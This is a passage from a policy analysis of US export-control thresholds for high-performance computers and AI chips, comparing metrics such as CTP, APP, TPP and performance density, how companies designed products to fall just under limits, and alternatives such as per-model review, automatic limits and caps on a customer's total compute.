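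One problem with CTP was that it gave too much weight to operations on short numbers. It multiplied an operation's speed by 1/3 + (bit length ÷ 96), so a 64-bit operation counted as 1 and a 16-bit operation as one half. If a processor could do four 16-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation, it scored twice as high for the 16-bit operations, whereas TPP would score both the same. By the early 2000s, cheap processors had fast short-number circuits for processing sound and video. BIS said that counting these circuits overstated a machine's scientific capability by up to a factor of two.

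Adjusted peak performance counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = W × peak 64-bit speed in teraFLOPS,

summed over a computer's processors. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply each instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. Under the 2006 limit of 0.75 WT, a vector machine needed a license from about 0.83 teraFLOPS and an ordinary one from 2.5. BIS chose the weights from benchmark results, and called the lower one a rough approximation. It wanted to control expensive, specialized supercomputers and stop controlling clusters of ordinary processors, which China was already building.

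This formula was sensible for the scientific computing of 2006, but AI later made short numbers valuable. Nvidia's H800 card performs 0.8 teraFLOPS at 64 bits, so it scores 0.72 WT even with the higher weight. That is below the 0.75 WT limit BIS set in 2006, although the card's TPP is more than twice the chip limit BIS set in 2022. Changing the 0.75 limit would not have fixed this, because the formula left out the arithmetic that AI developers use.

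The updates were also slow. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* reproduces a BIS rule that raised the limit. The Wassenaar members had agreed on the increase in December 2009, but the President didn't send the required report to Congress until February 2011. A later delay was shorter, with BIS publishing *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* in September 2016, less than a year after the members had agreed to the changes.

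### Cars at the edge of a tax bracket

Like chipmakers, carmakers design products to fall just on the favorable side of legal thresholds, and they sell enough models for economists to detect this statistically.

Under the US "gas guzzler" tax, a manufacturer owes nothing on a new car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or more and $1,000 on one rated just below, with further steps up to $7,700. Improving a car from 22.4 to 22.5 saves the manufacturer $1,000 per car, but it saves an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year only about 2.4 gallons of gasoline a year. Economists call such a jump in tax a notch. Official fuel-economy labels create smaller notches because they round to whole numbers, so a car rated at 29.5 is labeled 30.

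In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) looked for manipulation in how ratings are distributed around these points. If carmakers ignored the notches, ratings ending in .4 and .5 should be about equally common. Instead, ratings cluster just past the notches, and they conclude that carmakers adjust ratings precisely enough to "just qualify for more favorable treatment". The same method can't settle much about AI chips, because only a handful of chips lie near any limit. But the car evidence does show that large manufacturers can and will hit a legal target closely when the reward is large. The reward can be large for chips too, since Nvidia earned at least $12 billion in 2024 from a chip 32 points under a TPP limit.

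Some limits depend on a second attribute of the product. Japan's fuel-economy targets, for example, were lower for heavier cars. Under the targets for 2010, a car weighing up to 1,265 kilograms had to average 16 kilometres per litre, while one a kilogram heavier had to average only 13. This encouraged carmakers to add weight, which increases fuel use. Car weights bunched just above the points where the target dropped, and when Japan moved those points, the bunching moved too. About one car in ten became heavier because of the policy, by about 110 kilograms on average.

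Performance density has the same structure. Where the density limit of 3.2 applies, a data-center chip avoids 3A090 if

TPP < 3.2 × area.

The permitted TPP therefore rises with the size of the die, just as heavier Japanese cars were allowed to use more fuel. Each added square millimetre raises the permitted TPP by 3.2 points, up to the separate limit of 2,400.

Commerce's technical advisers faced a similar problem in 2000. One proposed replacement for MTOPS compared a computer's power use with its performance and divided the result by the size of its box. The advisers rejected it because two equally fast computers could get different scores if one had a bigger box. Performance density is easier to defend because a large die is expensive, whereas an empty box costs almost nothing, and because a die's computing power per square millimetre gives some indication of how advanced its manufacturing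 is.

There is no clear case of a company enlarging a die to lower its performance density. Nvidia built the H20 and L20 on dies it already had and reduced their computing speed, so the evidence of waste is weaker than in Japan. A company designing a chip from scratch to meet the rule would have more reason to add silicon.

### Omission, redesign and ageing

Two well-known laws describe how measures become less reliable once people use them to make decisions. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when a government relies on them for control. He was discussing monetary policy, where the relationship between interest rates and the money supply had broken down after officials tried to use it. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim in 1976, that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the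 more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it tracks. One of his examples was test scores, which are a reasonable sign of what students know until schools start teaching to the test.

Goodhart's law fits the 2022 limit closely. Before the rule, the most powerful AI chips had both high computing speed and fast links, so BIS could identify them by testing for both. Nvidia then made a chip with high computing speed but slower links. Under Campbell's law, using a measure to make decisions also distorts the activity being measured. The H20 is an example, because it is a very large and expensive die sold with most of its computing speed removed.

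A metric can fail in three ways, though people often cite these laws for all of them. It can omit something that matters, even if nobody tries to exploit the omission. A company can redesign its product to change the measured quantity. Or the limit can become outdated as products and their uses change. The table sorts the main episodes in the history of the chip controls by type of failure.

| Episode | Failure | Reason |
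|---|---|---|
| A800, H800, Biren's BR100 and Intel's Gaudi 2 for China | Redesign | The companies slowed the links to escape the 2022 limit |
| L20, L2 and RTX 4090D | Redesign | Nvidia cut computing speed to just under a limit |
| H20 used for decode | Omission | TPP and density leave out memory bandwidth |
| Large clusters of legal chips | Omission | 3A090 sets no limit on how many chips a customer buys |
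| Memory stacks sold separately until December 2024 | Omission | BIS measured only processors |
| Memory stacks shipped with a removable logic die | Redesign | Suppliers made memory look like a processor |
| Growing gap between the H20 and Nvidia's best chips | Ageing | The 2023 limits stayed fixed as chips improved |
| 4-bit arithmetic | Ageing | The same TPP allows more useful operations than before |

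The H20 is the hardest to classify. Nvidia redesigned it to comply, but the cut in computing speed did slow it for training, as BIS wanted. BIS missed its strength in decode, the stage that generates text, and the metric has that gap even without a redesign. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP but generate text at different speeds, and neither was designed around a limit on exports to China.

Some episodes don't belong in the table because they weren't failures of measurement. When smugglers shipped H100s to China, and when TSMC's die reached Huawei through a customer, the chips' TPP scores were correct and somebody evaded the control. Renting chips abroad doesn't belong either, because BIS didn't regulate it until November 2026.

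### The case for a published number

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, because drivers know what it requires before they set out, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court settles its exact meaning after the event. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to write, because the government has to work out their content in advance, but less to use, because people who want to comply don't have to estimate what an official will later decide. A rule therefore costs less overall when many people have to apply it many times.

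This supports a published TPP limit. BIS rewrote 3A090 once, but it expected exporters to apply it thousands of times a year, which they can do from a data sheet. If the test were whether a chip is "useful for advanced AI", each exporter would need an engineer and a lawyer, and different exporters might still reach different answers. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires.

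A company that cuts down a chip to fit the limit is complying with it, and the weaker chip may be what the limit is meant to produce. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on H20s instead of H800s, it would have needed nearly seven times as many chips to finish in the same time, which is the kind of obstacle BIS was trying to create.

A driver who slows to 54 miles per hour gives up the speed that makes speeding dangerous, but a chip designer has to give up only what the formula counts, and can then choose the design customers will value most from all the possible chips with a given score. Nvidia's H20, for example, has a TPP about a quarter higher than the L20's (2,368 compared with 1,912) but nearly five times the memory bandwidth. An official who set the limit with an average chip in mind would have underestimated what China could buy, because customers choose chips that are better than average for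 their score.

This does more damage when buyers can manage without the quantity that the government limits. DeepSeek's engineers could largely work around slow links, so the H800 was a serious failure of the 2022 rule. Nobody has found a comparable way to train a large model without computing power, so the 2023 rule's fixed limit works much better against training. It works poorly against decode, where a buyer can do without most of the computing speed.

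### Measuring more

The most direct way to correct the formula's omissions is to add memory or interconnect bandwidth. BIS considered both for computers before 2006 but adopted neither, explaining that the proposed alternatives to CTP were difficult to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. This objection is weaker for AI chips because manufacturers advertise the chips' memory bandwidth. BIS now uses that figure when it reviews license applications for China.

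Complex rules also have drawbacks. In response to the 2022 rule, a commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that companies unfamiliar with its details might "over-comply" and stop legal exports to be safe. Each new parameter also gives chip designers another limit to design up to, although having to satisfy several at once leaves them less freedom.

A government could instead test how fast a chip performs a standard task. Commerce's advisers considered this in 2000 and named Linpack, a program that ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve large systems of equations. A computer's Linpack result varied with its operating system, and the exporter might not know which operating system that was. Some industry representatives also said designers would get around any benchmark the government adopted. An AI benchmark would have similar problems, since better software can make the same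 chip faster after the sale.

Architectural limits, such as those Ning and Wentzlaff propose, would narrow the range of chips that fit under a given TPP. The 2006 formula included a simple version by giving vector processors three times the weight of others. That helped BIS separate two kinds of machine that CTP had not distinguished, but the distinction lost much of its value as vector supercomputers became rare. Architectural limits can therefore cover properties that TPP leaves out, but they are likely to become outdated. BIS would have to review them more often than TPP, with staff who understand chip design.

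### Judging purpose

Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether people know its content in advance. The architectural limits would be a complicated rule, whereas "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" is a simple standard that a company can comply with partly by choosing how it describes its chips.

In 1996, the United States also tried judging the buyer's purpose, through the separate computer limits for civilian and military buyers. Exporters had to decide which kind each buyer was, which GAO's *Export Controls* noted could be particularly difficult in China. According to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, exporters sent several computers without licenses to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user in 1997, which is why Congress required advance notice. The President abolished the separate limits in August 2000.

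A test of how the seller designed and marketed a chip is easier to enforce, because officials can read the advertisements, but it doesn't restrict what the buyer does with the chip.

Official discretion is the best answer to redesign. If BIS can control a new chip by letter, a company gains little by designing one just under a limit. But companies that can't predict the letters can lose money, as Nvidia did when it took a $4.5 billion charge for the H20. GAO's old complaint applies here too, because a company can't work out which chips officials will object to if the government hasn't said clearly what it is protecting. A standard also gives a dominant company a reason to act strategically, for instance by investing heavily in a product so that officials hesitate to ban it.

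Kaplow's reasoning supports using a published numerical limit for the thousands of shipments made each year and reviewing new models of leading AI chips individually. Only a few companies design these chips, and each releases a few models a year, so BIS could review each model before production, as it did when AMD asked about its chip in 2024. Designers would get an answer before paying for production, but BIS would need enough engineers and officials willing to commit to a decision early.

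### Limits that move

Scheduled revision can keep a threshold from becoming outdated. Aarne and Petrie argue that technical thresholds are always imperfect but still feasible, and that governments should monitor and renegotiate them. Officials revised the MTOPS limits on computers five times between 1993 and August 2000, which shows that frequent revision is possible. The revisions also show how the process can go wrong, because officials mostly asked what manufacturers were about to sell. Besides a schedule, officials need a stated purpose to decide whether to raise or lower a limit.

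Some of the experts GAO consulted suggested a limit that would adjust automatically to cover any computer fast enough to join the list of the world's 500 most powerful. A similar limit for chips could be set at a fixed share of the best American chip's TPP. At 15 percent, the limit would have been about 2,375 when the H100 was the best chip and 8,400 after the B300 came out. It would reach 21,000 with Rubin, which is also the number BIS chose for case-by-case review in January 2026.

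An automatic limit would save officials from arguing about every increase. It would preserve a relative lead while letting China's absolute capability grow, so it would suit a government that wants to stay a fixed distance ahead but not one that wants to keep a particular military capability out of China's reach. Nvidia could also raise the limit for its older chips by launching a new chip.

Announcing a tighter limit in advance can give buyers time to stockpile. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2023 that a six-month delay before the 2022 rule took effect would have let Chinese buyers do this with equipment and parts. A government can therefore safely schedule a review, but it has good reason to keep a planned tightening quiet until it takes effect.

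### Limiting the total

Clusters made the MTOPS limits ineffective, and of the remedies discussed here, only a limit on total computing power addresses clusters directly. It also weakens the incentive to redesign chips. If a customer has an allowance of 12 million TPP, as Chinese customers of foreign data centers now do without a license, halving a chip's TPP lets the customer use twice as many chips. The seller therefore has no reason to design a chip with a TPP of 2,368 instead of 2,432.

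A total limit is also less abrupt than a limit on each chip, because a more powerful chip uses more of the allowance instead of becoming forbidden. Similarly, a car tax that changed with every tenth of a mile per gallon would remove the reward for stopping at exactly 22.5. The allowance still has a cutoff, but customers reach it by accumulating chips, which chip designers can't control. A total limit based on TPP would still miss what TPP leaves out, such as memory bandwidth, so a customer with a fixed allowance would prefer chips with a lot of memory bandwidth for each point of TPP.

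The main drawback of limiting a customer's total is the supervision it requires. Officials need a data sheet and a shipping record to enforce a limit on each chip. For a limit on the total, they also need to know how many chips the customer already has, who controls them and which sites work together, and to keep checking after the sale. GAO's experts discussed attaching monitoring devices to exported computers. They warned that the buyer would have to cooperate, that an unsupervised buyer could tamper with the device, and that even a working device couldn't show what the computer was being used for.
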